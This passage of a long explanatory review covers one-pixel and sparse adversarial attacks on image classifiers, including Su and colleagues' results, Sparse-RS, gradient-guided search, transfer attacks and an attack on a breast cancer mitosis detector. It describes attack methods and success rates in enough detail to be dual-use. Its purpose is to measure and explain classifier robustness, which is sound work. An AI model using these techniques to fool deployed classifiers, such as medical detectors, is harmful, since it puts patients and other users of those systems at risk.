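The vision transformer ViT-B/16 was no safer against STROKE than ResNet-50, although it is a newer type of network than the convolutional ones that Su and colleagues attacked. But 1% of a 224 by 224 image is still about 500 pixels. STROKE also applies its area limit to the average over a batch of images, so a single image may exceed it.

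Scattered pixels seem to do more damage per pixel than connected marks. Sparse-RS fooled a ResNet-50 on 94.6% of images with 50 pixels, a tenth of STROKE's nominal area, and used fewer queries on average than STROKE. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different samples and possibly different trained weights. Scratches and patches have the possible advantage that someone could put them on a real object, but Gupta and colleagues tested theirs only on digital images.

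### When only the label is visible

An attacker who sees only the label is hardly at a disadvantage when changing one pixel of a CIFAR-10 image, because the sweep of 8,192 combinations only requires checking whether the label changes. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan's first attack used the same check.

When they can change more pixels, label-only attackers usually start with an image that the model already gets wrong and restore as many original pixels as they can while keeping the label wrong. The simplest version is the Pointwise Attack, which adds black and white specks until the model makes a mistake, then goes through the changed pixels one at a time and restores each one if the label stays wrong.

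SparseEvo, which Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe introduced in 2022, uses an evolutionary algorithm for the same purpose. Each candidate is a mask that marks which pixels come from the original picture and which come from a starting image with a different label. The attacker combines and alters masks, rejects any that bring back the true label, and favours those that keep the result closer to the original. The attacker uses the label only to rule out candidates, and can measure the distance to the original without querying the model.

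Croce and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much less effective an attack is without the model's probabilities. On two handwritten-digit classifiers designed to resist several kinds of attack, with changes to 12 pixels allowed, the Pointwise Attack produced error rates of 31% and 23%, while Sparse-RS, which uses the model's scores, reached 55% and 51%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the probabilities, because the search methods also differ and the Pointwise figures come from an earlier paper.

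### Attacking through a copy

Some attackers can't test their altered images on the target, perhaps because it allows few queries or is monitored for suspicious ones. Papernot and colleagues proposed a way around this in 2016. The attacker sends the target a set of images, records the labels, and trains a substitute model to predict the same labels. The attacker has access to the substitute's gradients, so they can run a white-box attack on it to produce adversarial examples to use against the target. The method needs label queries to train the substitute, but none to search for the change to a particular image.

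Adversarial examples made on one model can be used to attack another only if they transfer, meaning that they fool both. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan tested this with their local search on CIFAR-10. Between 25% and 43% of the images that fooled their original network also fooled modified versions with different learning rates, filter sizes or numbers of layers. These versions were similar to the original, so a less similar target would probably be harder to fool.

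Transferred attacks succeed much less often when the attacker wants a particular wrong label. Croce and colleagues used a ResNet to make 50-by-50-pixel patches meant to give any image a chosen label, then tested them on a VGG network. These patches succeeded 1.3% or 3.3% of the time, depending on the method, while patches made by querying the VGG directly reached 72.9%. Neither experiment used a one-pixel budget.

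GreedyPixel, a 2025 attack by Wang and colleagues, uses both a substitute model and queries to the target. It ranks the pixels once using the substitute's gradients, then sets them one at a time in that order. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports a test that used the target itself as the substitute, which should give the best possible ranking. With 20 pixels, GreedyPixel still left 48% to 69% of the test images correctly classified on nine CIFAR-10 models trained to resist other attacks, while Sparse-RS left 6% to 18%. The fixed order is a likely reason, since Sparse-RS can drop a pixel that turns out to be a poor choice.

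### Using gradients to measure robustness

The same paper introduces Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), which uses gradients to guide the swaps in Sparse-RS. GRS is not a black-box attack because it needs gradients. It is used to measure robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried.

At each step, GRS picks pixels to add and remove at random, using the gradient to favour promising ones. It also uses the gradient to choose an extreme colour for each new pixel, and keeps the swap only if the model's actual margin falls. After trying a pixel, it doesn't try that pixel again until a swap succeeds. The margin check matters most. When GRS accepted every swap instead, the share of images on which the attack failed rose by 11.5 to 29.2 percentage points across five CIFAR-10 test settings.

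The usual benchmark for such attacks is sparse-AutoAttack, which runs three attacks and counts an image as broken if any succeeds. Two are versions of a gradient-based attack called sPGD, and the third is Sparse-RS. Which attack is stronger depends on the model. On an ImageNet transformer called XCiT, with a 50-pixel limit, the better version of sPGD was stronger, leaving 30.5% of images correctly classified compared with 40.3% for Sparse-RS. On two CIFAR-10 models trained against sPGD, Sparse-RS was stronger, leaving 35% and 61% correctly classified, while sPGD left at least 75% on each.

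*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compares GRS with sparse-AutoAttack on 18 settings, 13 on CIFAR-10 and five on ImageNet. GRS was significantly stronger on eight, not significantly different on nine and significantly weaker on one, where it left 6.4% of the images unbroken and sparse-AutoAttack left 4.7%. GRS also used less computation, with 3 units per image compared with up to 7 for sparse-AutoAttack's three attacks combined.

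Sparse-AutoAttack and GRS each miss some adversarial examples that the other finds. On XCiT, sparse-AutoAttack failed on 28.4% of the images and GRS failed on 26.4%, but only 23.4% withstood both. Robust accuracy measured with either attack is therefore an upper limit on the true figure.

The 18 settings use budgets of 5 to 50 pixels, so they don't measure robustness to a single changed pixel. To test that on CIFAR-10, a model's owner can run the sweep of 8,192 combinations and then try intermediate colours on the images that the model classified correctly every time.

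## How often is one pixel enough?

Su and colleagues found that changing one pixel can make a convolutional network misclassify 23% to 35% of the ordinary CIFAR-10 images it otherwise classifies correctly. Their better-known rates of 64% to 73% come from a noisier set of test images.

### Two test sets

For their main experiment, Su and colleagues attacked 500 random images per network from the Kaggle version of CIFAR-10, running nine targeted searches on each image. They also attacked images from the original CIFAR-10 test set, but only those that the network had classified correctly. They used 500 of these images per network for a non-targeted attack, with one search per image, and 300 for a targeted attack.

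| Images and goal | AllConv | Network in Network | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle, any wrong label | 68.71% | 72.85% | 63.53% |
| Kaggle, one chosen wrong label | 19.82% | 23.15% | 17.09% |
| Original, any wrong label | 22.60% | 35.20% | 31.40% |
| Original, one chosen wrong label | 3.56% | 4.93% | 6.00% |

The rates for a chosen label are averages over all nine wrong labels. The three non-targeted rates on the Kaggle images can't have come from a single run on exactly 500 images, because each would then be a multiple of 0.2 percentage points, and none of them is.

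With 500 images, a rate of around 30% has a sampling error of about 4 points either way, so AllConv's lower rate on the original images is probably a real difference, while the gap between the other two networks could be due to chance. The order of the networks also changes between the test sets, with VGG16 the hardest to fool on the Kaggle images and AllConv the hardest on the originals. Su and colleagues suggest that a network's relative robustness depends on how confidently it classifies the images. However, they also removed a pooling layer from Network in Network and a normalisation step from AllConv between the two experiments, so the networks weren't identical.

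### Why the Kaggle rates are so much higher

The experiments differ in two notable ways. The Kaggle images contain added noise and distortions, and Su and colleagues didn't exclude the ones the networks already misclassified.

The published accuracies put a limit on how much the second difference can matter. AllConv classified 86.94% of the Kaggle images correctly, so about 13.06% were already wrong. Suppose the attack "succeeded" on every one of those. The success rate on the correctly classified images would then be

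(68.71 − 13.06) / 86.94 = 64.0%.

The same calculation gives 69.0% for Network in Network and 57.3% for VGG16. If the attacked samples were typical of the test set, leaving out the existing errors would lower the rates by at most about 4 to 6 points. The rates on the two test sets differ by 32 to 46 points.

The limit holds even if images the network already misclassified didn't count as automatic successes. Su and colleagues describe the true labels of the Kaggle images as "predicted by the target CNNs", which probably means they treated the network's own answer as the correct one. An attack on a misclassified image would then still have to change the network's answer, though that might be easier than for most images.

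The number of searches doesn't explain the gap either. On the original images, the nine targeted searches fooled the three networks on 22.67%, 32.00% and 30.33% of the images, almost the same rates as the single non-targeted search. The gap therefore most likely comes from the images themselves. Su and colleagues point out that the networks were more accurate and more confident on the original images, which makes the attack harder. If a network scores "cat" only slightly above "dog", a smaller change in the scores is enough to switch its prediction.

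### Which rate answers which question

The original test set is the better guide to how often an attacker can turn a right answer into a wrong one, because every success there is on an image the network would otherwise have classified correctly. The attack succeeds on roughly one image in four for AllConv and one in three for the other two networks.

The Kaggle rates are more relevant to a system that receives poor images, for example from a cheap or damaged camera. But they come from one mixture of noise, blur, rotation and clipping, and a different mixture could give a different rate.

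An attacker who needs a particular wrong label succeeds on about one in five of the Kaggle images, but only one in 17 to one in 28 of the originals. Multiplying these targeted rates by nine, the number of wrong labels, gives the average number of wrong labels the attacker can reach per image. For AllConv, the average is 1.8 on the Kaggle images and 0.3 on the originals, where most images can't be moved to any wrong label.

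### Three and five pixels

Allowing a few more pixels raises the success rate, especially for targeted attacks. On the Kaggle images, three pixels fooled AllConv 86.53% of the time, up from 68.71% with one. Five pixels fooled Network in Network 86.34% of the time, up from 72.85%. Because the three-pixel and five-pixel results come from different networks, comparing them doesn't show whether the fourth and fifth pixels help.

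An early preprint of the same paper has a cleaner comparison, with all three budgets tested on AllConv:

| Pixels changed | Any wrong label | One chosen wrong label | Wrong labels reached per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.8% | 23.46% | 2.1 |
| 3 | 82.0% | 35.52% | 3.2 |
| 5 | 87.3% | 42.78% | 3.9 |

The last column is the targeted rate multiplied by nine. Changing five pixels instead of one raised the non-targeted rate by less than a fifth but nearly doubled the targeted rate. Many of the extra targeted successes therefore came from images that one pixel could already push to some other wrong label.

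### Cats become dogs

One-pixel attacks succeed more often between some pairs of classes than others. Su and colleagues counted the successful attacks for each pair of original and target class and found that images of cats could be made to classify as dogs far more easily than as automobiles. The dog and cat pair also stood out on the original test set.

Most pairs of classes were about equally vulnerable in both directions, but there were exceptions. On the original images, the attack often caused ships to be classified as airplanes, but seldom the reverse. On the Kaggle images, the attack on Network in Network caused many ships to be misclassified but few other images to be classified as ships. The exceptions differed between networks, and Su and colleagues concluded that an attacker would find them hard to exploit.

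An average success rate doesn't show these differences. One-pixel attacks would probably succeed less often against a system that only has to tell animals from vehicles, because a cat labelled as a dog is still labelled as an animal. But individual images can be far more vulnerable than is typical for their class. In one extreme case, Su and colleagues could make AllConv give a picture of a dog any of the nine wrong labels by changing a single pixel.

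### Larger photographs

On ImageNet, Su and colleagues attacked 150 random test photographs and fooled AlexNet on 16.04% of them. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 11% to 23%. They tested only one network and one way of resizing the photographs. They note that cropping the centre instead could change both the network's accuracy and the attack's success rate.

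The 16% could be too low or too high as an estimate for correctly classified photographs. It could be too low because the search covered a much smaller share of the possible changes than on CIFAR-10. But AlexNet labelled only 57.26% of the test photographs correctly, so if the sample included photographs it got wrong, the rate for those it got right could be well below 16%.

The drop from CIFAR-10 is also hard to attribute to image size alone. AlexNet is a different network, its task has 1,000 classes instead of ten, and the search used a different fitness function. Training the same kind of network on the same pictures at several resolutions would isolate the effect of image size.

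### Where "70.97%" comes from

Many readers know different figures for the one-pixel attack, success on 70.97% of images with an average confidence of 97.47%. Both are averages across three networks, from a preprint that Su and colleagues posted on 16 November 2017. The success rates for the individual networks were 73.80%, 73.04% and 66.08%.

In that preprint, a search ran for up to 75 generations and stopped early only if the target class reached a probability of 99%, compared with 50% or 90% in the later versions. The higher threshold probably explains much of the very high confidence.

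Su and colleagues later reported a success rate only about 3 points lower than in the preprint, but a confidence more than 23 points lower. The Kaggle results for the three networks average a 68.36% success rate and 73.22% confidence, while a revised abstract gives 67.97% and 74.03%. The two success rates differ slightly because the later text gives a lower rate for Network in Network.

The early numbers had already spread by then. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, a survey from January 2018, repeated both when they were only two months old, with the caution that Su and colleagues "claimed" the result. But anyone who takes the numbers from the survey today gets a confidence figure that the revised paper no longer supports.

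Morshed and colleagues write in a newer summary that early success rates reached "up to 68%" on CIFAR-10, but 68% is the average across the three networks, and the highest rate was 72.85%.

The revised paper also keeps some statements from the preprint that don't match its new results. In the preprint, Su and colleagues compared their attack with two others and concluded that one pixel was enough for "most of the natural images", based on rates of 73.04% and 66.08%. The revised comparison uses the original test set, where the rates are 35.20% and 31.40%, but the word "most" remains in the conclusion, although it is true only of the Kaggle images and not of those in the comparison. The revised discussion of ImageNet also gives a confidence of 5.53%, while the results table gives 22.91%.

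### A breast cancer classifier

The attack by Korpihalkola and colleagues on IBM's breast cancer detector shows how much the direction of an error can matter. They used images from TUPAC16, a 2016 competition in assessing how fast tumours grow. Its dataset has 500 microscope images of whole tissue slides, which IBM's software cuts into small patches labelled "mitosis" or "normal".

Korpihalkola and colleagues kept only patches that the detector classified correctly and with high confidence, meaning a score of at least 0.9 for mitosis or at most 0.1 for normal tissue. They then tried to make the detector miss mitosis, which would hide a sign of disease, and to cause false alarms by making it detect mitosis in normal tissue.

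| | Mitosis to normal | Normal to mitosis |
|---|---|---|
| Patches attacked | 5,343 | 80,725 |
| Searches that continued past the starting population | 3,749 | 205 |
| Attacks that pushed the score past 0.5 | 3,407 | 173 |
| Success rate among continued searches | 91% | 84% |
| Success rate among all patches | 64% | 0.2% |

The last row shows how much the success rate differs between the two directions if searches that stopped immediately count as failures. Morshed and colleagues repeat the published 91% next to the full count of 5,343 mitosis patches, which makes the attack look more successful than it was.

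Korpihalkola and colleagues suspect that the detector has learned to associate large dark blobs with mitosis. This would fit their results, in which the altered pixel was pure yellow in 2,214 of the attacks on mitosis patches. In the example they print, it lies inside a dark area. One bright pixel might disrupt a dark blob, but one pixel can't create a large blob. They didn't test this explanation directly.

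Each one-pixel attack in the paper's experiment changed the label of one small patch. This result is narrower than the claim in the abstract that changing one pixel of a whole-slide image can reverse the automatic diagnosis. If a slide's overall result depends on many patches, an attacker would probably have to alter a pixel in many of them.

Even so, the 64% success rate is about twice the rate on clean CIFAR-10 images, although one pixel is a smaller part of these patches (0.024%, compared with 0.098%). A larger image doesn't guarantee a lower success rate, because the rate also depends on the features the network has learned.

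### Newer networks

The well-known success rates were measured on convolutional networks from before 2018, mostly with images of 32 by 32 pixels. Morshed and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of one-pixel and similar attacks published up to February 2026 and found that most tested older convolutional networks. Almost none had standardised results for vision transformers, and only four used a highly diverse set of images. They warn against treating this gap as evidence that newer networks are either safer or more vulnerable.

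Tests with attacks that spread small changes over the image can't show how often one pixel is enough. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* argues that a network may be vulnerable to those attacks but not to one-pixel changes, or the reverse.

Morshed and colleagues provide more evidence on residual networks, in which shortcut connections carry signals past some layers. They list an experiment on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images in which the attack fooled LeNet, a small early convolutional network, on 2,934 images (58.68%). They also list 1,638 successes (32.8%), which probably belong to the residual network in the same experiment. For a larger residual network, a ResNet-50 that classifies medical images, they report that accuracy fell from 88% to 69%, a drop equal to about 22% of the images it originally got right.

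Hong, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness*, tested five CIFAR-10 models, including three small transformers. They compared differential evolution with a white-box method called concolic testing, which works as follows:

1. Run the model on the image and record each point where the calculation could have taken a different path, such as a comparison between two numbers.
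2. Ask a constraint solver for a new pixel value that would send the calculation down another path.
3. Run the model on the new image and check whether the label has changed.
4. If not, pick another path and try again, starting with those that seem to have the most influence on the model's answer.

The solver could change only one of the 3,072 input values, which is one colour channel of one pixel. Each method had 900 seconds per image.

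| Model | Parameters | Differential evolution | Concolic testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 1 layer | 395,609 | 4% | 46% |
| Transformer, 2 layers | 396,769 | 8% | 54% |
| Transformer, 8 blocks | 108,262 | 9% | 40% |
| ResNet18 | 11,183,562 | 21% | 85% |
| VGG16 | 14,995,146 | 33% | 75% |

Differential evolution's much lower success rate on the transformers doesn't establish that they are safer than the convolutional networks, because the search can miss attacks that exist. Across all five models, the solver succeeded in 236 cases where differential evolution failed, and differential evolution succeeded in only 11 where the solver failed. Hong and colleagues attribute the low rates for differential evolution to a search that got stuck or ran out of queries, and warn against treating the remaining images as robust.

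The rates also need care because Hong and colleagues used only the first 100 test images and didn't exclude those the models already got wrong. They counted any change of label as a success, even one that might have corrected a mistake. The 33% success rate against VGG16 with differential evolution is close to the 31.40% that Su and colleagues found on the original images, but with 100 images the sampling error is about 9 points either way.

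The solver's 85% on ResNet18 is surprisingly high for an attack limited to one colour channel. Hong and colleagues confirmed each change of label by running the original model, so the errors are real for the inputs they used. But the solver could choose any number between 0 and 1, while an ordinary image file stores only 256 levels per channel, so some of the successful values may stop working when rounded to the nearest level.

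In one of the paper's own checks, on the two-layer transformer, random values for a pixel chosen in the same way changed the label in only 1% to 5% of tests. The values that work must therefore cover a small part of the range on most images, though that part could still span one level or more. Since the solver changes a single known input value for each image, trying all 256 levels of that value would show whether any of them changes the label, using 256 queries per image.

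The three transformers are also far smaller than commonly used vision transformers. The one-layer model treats each pixel as a separate unit of input, whereas a standard vision transformer such as ViT-B/16 first groups pixels into 16-by-16 blocks. An altered pixel is then one of 256 in its block, and the results for the small models can't show how much this weakens its effect.

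## Why can one pixel change the answer?

One pixel can change a classifier's answer if recolouring it lowers the margin by more than the original image's margin. Whether this happens depends on how large the original margin is and how strongly the logits respond to that pixel.

### A linear example

Suppose a linear classifier tells cats from dogs in grey images of 32 by 32 pixels, with values between 0 and 1. It multiplies each pixel's value by a fixed weight and adds up the results, plus a constant, to get the margin. A picture of a cat has a margin of 1.5. One of its pixels has a value of 0.1 and a weight of −2, and the other 1,023 pixels have weights of 0.05 or −0.05. Raising the first pixel to 0.9 changes the margin by

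−2 × (0.9 − 0.1) = −1.6.

The margin falls to −0.1, and the classifier answers "dog".

The attacker could get the same answer by moving every pixel 8 levels out of 255, or 0.031, in whichever direction lowers the margin. The heavily weighted pixel then lowers the margin by only 0.06. Each of the others lowers it by less than 0.002, but together they lower it by 1.60, for a total of about 1.67.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain adversarial examples by this second route. If a linear model has n inputs with an average weight of size m, and the attacker moves each input by ε in the right direction, the score changes by

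ε × m × n.

The change in the margin grows with the number of inputs even though ε stays the same, so a large enough image needs only faint changes. Those changes must be in the right directions, however. If the attacker chose the directions at random in the cat example, most of the contributions would cancel out and the margin would typically move by about 0.08. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Moving every pixel by a quarter of the brightness scale in the worst direction raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

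The effect of a one-pixel attack is one weight multiplied by one change in pixel value, so a larger n does not increase it. The attack works in the example because the pixel's weight is 40 times that of the others and its value changes by most of the possible range. Morshed and colleagues argue that each pixel carries more weight in a low-resolution image, which would be true of a linear classifier that reached the same margin with fewer pixels.

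### Does the attack disprove the linear account?

Su and colleagues suggest that small changes adding up over many dimensions "might not be necessary" to explain why images are so sensitive, since they changed only one pixel. Their result shows that an attacker needn't change many inputs, but it is much weaker evidence against Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation.

One reason is that the two attacks change images in different ways. Goodfellow and colleagues set out to explain why changes too faint to notice can fool a classifier. Su and colleagues changed the attacked pixel by about half the colour range on average, which is a large change to that pixel. A linear model can be vulnerable to both attacks, as the cat example shows, so success with one pixel isn't evidence against linearity either.

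The one-pixel attack also fails on most clean images. Su and colleagues compare it with Goodfellow and colleagues' method, which changes all 1,024 pixels. That method fooled Network in Network on 93.67% of images and VGG16 on 90.93%, while the one-pixel attack succeeded on about a third.

Changing a single pixel may have many small effects that add up inside the network. AllConv's first layer has 96 filters, each of which slides a 3 by 3 pixel window across the image. A pixel away from the edge falls inside nine positions of each window, so changing it can alter 864 of the layer's outputs. In Network in Network, whose first layer has 192 filters of 5 by 5 pixels, it can alter 4,800. Later layers combine these outputs, and many modest changes could produce a large change in a logit. Su and colleagues showed that an attack does not need to combine small changes across many pixels, but they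 did not test whether it depends on small effects adding up inside the network.

### Lines and boxes

Su and colleagues illustrate the geometry with a three-pixel grey image. Changing one pixel moves the image along one of three perpendicular lines that meet at the original, and changing two moves it within one of three planes.

Changing one pixel of a grey image, while keeping the others fixed, moves the image along a line in the space of possible images. A 32 by 32 grey image has 1,024 such lines, one for each pixel. A colour image of the same size has 1,024 three-dimensional boxes instead, because each pixel has three colour values. A one-pixel attack can succeed only if a decision boundary, the surface where the classifier's answer changes, cuts through at least one of these lines or boxes.

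However close the boundary is, one pixel can change the answer only if changing that pixel alone can reach it. In the cat example, the boundary is 0.59 away at its nearest point, but 1.5 / 2 = 0.75 away when only the heavily weighted pixel changes. That pixel starts at 0.1 and can rise by 0.9, which is enough to reach the boundary.

If all 1,024 pixels instead have a weight of 0.05 or −0.05 and the margin stays at 1.5, the shortest distance grows only to 0.94. But changing the answer with a single pixel would require moving it by 1.5 / 0.05 = 30, and no pixel can move by more than 1. The attacker would have to change at least 30 pixels.

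### Are images with small margins easier to attack?

All else being equal, a smaller margin brings the boundary closer along every line, so images with small margins should be the most vulnerable. Su and colleagues suggest that this explains differences between networks and classes, but they don't report the margins of the images they attacked. The higher success rate on the noisy Kaggle images is indirect evidence for this explanation, because noise may also change how strongly a network responds to each pixel.

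Kügler, Distergoft and colleagues (2018) ran a more direct test in *Exploring Adversarial Examples*, using a task simple enough that they could try every possible one-pixel change. They reduced the problem of finding a surgical instrument's orientation to black-and-white pictures of a straight line through the centre. The correct label was 1 if the line's angle was between 0° and 40°, and 0 otherwise, so they knew exactly how far each picture was from a change of label.

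Kügler and colleagues made 15 sets of pictures, from 16 by 16 to 80 by 80 pixels, and trained five small convolutional networks on each set. Every network saw every possible picture in its set during training and classified them all correctly. The researchers then flipped each pixel of each picture in turn, which produced about 70 million altered pictures for the largest set.

All 75 networks made mistakes on some of them, but only when the line's angle was close to 0° or 40°. This supports the prediction about small margins, but Kügler and colleagues measured distance as an angle, not as a difference between logits, so a network could have a large margin close to 40° or a small one far from it. To test the prediction on photographs, a researcher could record each image's margin before the attack and compare the attack's success rates on images with small and large margins.

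The share of flips that caused a mistake fell as the pictures got larger, but this doesn't necessarily mean fewer pictures were vulnerable. An 80 by 80 picture has 25 times as many pixels as a 16 by 16 one, so the share would fall even if each picture kept the same number of vulnerable pixels.

A small margin may not always be necessary for one pixel to change the answer. In one extreme case, Su and colleagues made AllConv assign a picture of a dog to each of the nine other classes, with nearly 100% confidence each time. Each change moved the picture well past the decision boundary, so a pixel with the same effect could have flipped an image with a considerably larger margin.

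### Which pixels matter

In Kügler and colleagues' pictures, the most damaging pixels were usually some distance from the line. Flipping them didn't make the angle any harder to read, so the attacker didn't cause the networks' mistakes by destroying the relevant information.

In photographs, pixels on the object seem to matter more than pixels in the background. *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space* (2021) compares one-pixel attacks on different parts of CIFAR-10 images. Against a VGG-16 network, the attack succeeded on 43.40% of images when it could change any pixel, 41.60% when it was limited to the foreground, and 18.20% when it was limited to the background. Most successful attacks therefore had an effective pixel available on the object, though a background pixel was sometimes enough.

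### How the change spreads through a network

In *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack*, Vargas and Su traced the effect of a single pixel through a ResNet. They compared the network's feature maps, which are the grids of numbers that its filters produce at each layer, for the original image and the altered one. Their "propagation map" for a layer is computed as follows:

1. Run both images through the network and save the layer's feature maps.
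2. Subtract the altered image's maps from the original's, position by position.
3. At each position, take either the largest difference across all the filters or the average difference.

As a formula, the version with the largest difference is

PMᵢ = maxₖ (FMᵢ,ₖ − FMᵢ,ₖᵃᵈᵛ),

where i is the layer, k is the filter and "adv" marks the altered image. The paper's abstract describes absolute differences, but the printed formula has no absolute value. Read literally, it would overlook a position where every strong change was an increase, and increases and decreases could cancel out in the average version.

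In one attack that made a network misclassify a CIFAR-10 image as an automobile, the change began as a small spot and spread through the layers. By the last layer, it strongly affected more than a quarter of the map. The largest differences were close in size to the highest values the original image produced in the same layer. They grew in some layers and shrank in others, while the average difference stayed roughly constant.

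The structure of a convolutional network allows a change to one pixel to spread. With 3 by 3 windows, one pixel can affect a 3 by 3 area after the first layer, 5 by 5 after the second and 7 by 7 after the third. After 16 such layers, a pixel in the centre can affect the whole of a 32 by 32 grid, and layers that shrink the grid speed this up. However, the structure doesn't guarantee that the change will still be strong after spreading that far.

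The failed attacks show that a strong effect isn't sufficient. Vargas and Su describe three:

- On a picture of a cat, the effect faded until it was almost imperceptible in the last layer.
- On a picture of a horse, it spread at least as strongly as in the successful attack. The network's confidence dropped from 99% to 52%, but the label stayed the same.
- On a picture of an airplane, it also spread strongly, but the confidence dropped only from 100% to 99%.

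If one other class held all the remaining probability for the horse, its margin fell from about 4.6 to 0.08. The same drop would have flipped the label of an image that started with a slightly smaller margin. In the airplane example, by contrast, a large change inside the network hardly affected the answer, probably because the last layers weigh the features differently for each class. The effects of a large change on a logit can cancel out, or the change can move all the logits by similar amounts. In both cases, the margin stays almost the same.

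The same pattern held across 1,000 attacks on the ResNet, of which 318 succeeded. The average difference in each layer was about the same for successes and failures. The successful pixels were mostly closer to the centre of the image, and the failed ones were more spread out. Propagation maps show how a single pixel can affect the whole network, but not why one pixel changes the label and another doesn't.

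Vargas and Su suggest that the altered pixel draws the network's "attention" away from the features it would normally use. They call this the conflicting saliency hypothesis and leave testing it to later work.

### Does the exact position matter?

Vargas and Su also tested whether a successful change still works on a different pixel. They took every successful attack on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and applied the same change to a random pixel elsewhere in the image or to one of the eight pixels next to the original.

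| Where they applied the change | LeNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| A random pixel | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| A neighbouring pixel | 33.1% | 31.3% |

On LeNet, moving the change to a neighbouring pixel worked about seven times as often as moving it to a random one, and on the ResNet ten times as often. Vulnerable pixels therefore tend to cluster, which helps a search such as differential evolution because a candidate near one may already show some progress.

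Vargas and Su conclude that the vulnerable parts of an image are receptive fields, the patches that feed into a given neuron, rather than individual pixels. Neighbouring pixels share many of these patches. With a 3 by 3 window, each pixel falls inside nine window positions, and two adjacent pixels share six of them. But a filter multiplies each position in its window by a different weight, so the same change one pixel to the left can have a different effect. About two-thirds of the attacks failed when moved to a neighbouring pixel, so Vargas and Su's description of nearby pixels as "equally vulnerable" is too strong.

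### Why the gradient can mispredict a pixel's effect

In a linear classifier, the weights give the exact effect of changing a pixel by any amount. In a neural network, the nearest equivalent is the gradient, but the gradient may be quite different at the pixel's new colour than at its original one.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* puts a limit on the error. Let v be the change to pixel i, g the gradient of the margin with respect to that pixel's channels, and Δm the true change in the margin. The gradient predicts a change of g · v, which means multiplying each channel's gradient by its change and adding up the results. Lemma 1 states that

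|Δm − g · v| ≤ λC / 2,

where C is the number of colour channels and λ is the local curvature, meaning the fastest rate at which the gradient can change as the pixel's colour changes.

In the proof, the pixel moves in a straight line from its old colour to its new one. At a fraction t of the way, the gradient can differ from its starting value by at most λ × t × ‖v‖, where ‖v‖ is the length of the line. Adding up the error along the line gives at most λ‖v‖² / 2. No channel can move by more than 1, so ‖v‖² is at most C.

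For a colour pixel, the gradient's prediction of the change in margin can be wrong by at most 1.5λ. Suppose λ is 1 and the gradient predicts that a new colour will lower the margin by 2. The true fall is then between 0.5 and 3.5, so the change is certain to help the attacker. If the gradient predicts a fall of only 1, the true change could be anything from a fall of 2.5 to a rise of 0.5.

This problem is less severe for small steps. Moving every channel by one level out of 255, instead of across its full range, makes the predicted effect 255 times smaller, but it makes the limit on the error 255 × 255 = 65,025 times smaller.

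Measurements suggest that the gradient's errors are large in practice. The paper compares the predicted and true effects of changing one more pixel part-way through a search. The correlation was only 0.10 to 0.28 on nine CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist other attacks, and −0.09 on an ordinarily trained one. On two ImageNet networks, the gradient predicted that changing the most promising 0.1% of pixels would lower the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, but changing them raised it by 0.02 to 0.05. The search had already changed several pixels without success, so the gradient may be more reliable for the first pixel on a clean image.

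Lemma 1 assumes that the gradient changes smoothly, but most of these networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. The gradient jumps where a unit switches between the two. The paper also doesn't estimate λ for any network, so the lemma explains why predictions can fail but not how often they will.

### Resisting faint changes and resisting one strong change

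The linear example shows why a classifier can resist one kind of change and not the other. The effect of a faint change to every pixel depends on the sum of all the weights' sizes, while the effect of a one-pixel change depends on a single weight. The table compares three linear classifiers, each with a margin of 1.5:

| Weights | Largest fall from one pixel | Fall from 8 levels on every pixel |
|---|---|---|
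| One of −2, the rest ±0.05 | 1.8 | 1.67 |
| All ±0.05 | 0.05 | 1.61 |
| One of −2, the rest ±0.001 | 1.8 | 0.09 |

The first classifier is vulnerable to both attacks, the second only to the faint attack, and the third only to the one-pixel attack. The first column assumes that the attacker raises the heavily weighted pixel from 0.1 to 1.

Curvature is another reason one pixel can change a neural network's answer. Testing a network with changes of up to 8 levels shows how it behaves close to the original image. A one-pixel attack can change a single pixel by more than ten times as much, and the network may behave quite differently that far from the original.

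Kotyan and Vargas (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Assessment*, measured both kinds of robustness on 100 random CIFAR-10 images. They attacked a ResNet and a CapsNet, a network whose neurons work in small groups called capsules, with two evolutionary search methods. The table gives the higher success rate of the two:

| Network | 1 pixel | 10 pixels | Every pixel, up to 1 level | Every pixel, up to 10 levels |
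|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 24% | 85% | 33% | 83% |
| CapsNet | 21% | 57% | 13% | 97% |

When ten pixels were changed strongly, CapsNet was much harder to fool than the ResNet, but it was easier to fool when every pixel could change by up to 10 levels. A ranking based on one attack would be wrong for the other attack. When only one pixel was changed, the difference between the networks was too small to mean much in a sample of 100.

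Training against faint changes can still help against strong ones. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports the share of CIFAR-10 images that four networks still classified correctly after sparse-AutoAttack:

| Changes the network was trained to resist | 5 pixels | 10 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| Faint changes everywhere (L-infinity) | 44.3% | 23.6% |
| Changes of limited straight-line length (L2) | 59.7% | 31.3% |
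| Strong changes to a few pixels (L0) | 72.9% | 59.2% |

The network trained against faint changes did far better than the ordinary one, though not as well as the one trained against few-pixel attacks. The networks differ in other parts of their training, so the gaps aren't due to the type of attack alone. The paper has no results for a single pixel.

Croce and colleagues found a similar benefit from training against changes with a limited L1 norm, the sum of the sizes of all the changes. A network trained this way was less vulnerable when they changed 24 pixels. Under an L1 limit, an attacker can concentrate the whole change on a few pixels, so this training can include changes much closer to a one-pixel attack than those in L-infinity training.

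## What is a reject option, and when does it work?

A reject option lets a classifier decline to answer when it is unsure. This may help because even networks trained to resist changed pixels get some images wrong. It works well if the classifier is usually less confident when it is wrong. The idea is much older than adversarial examples. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2024), dates it to 1970, when the aim was to avoid ordinary mistakes.

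### Chow's rule

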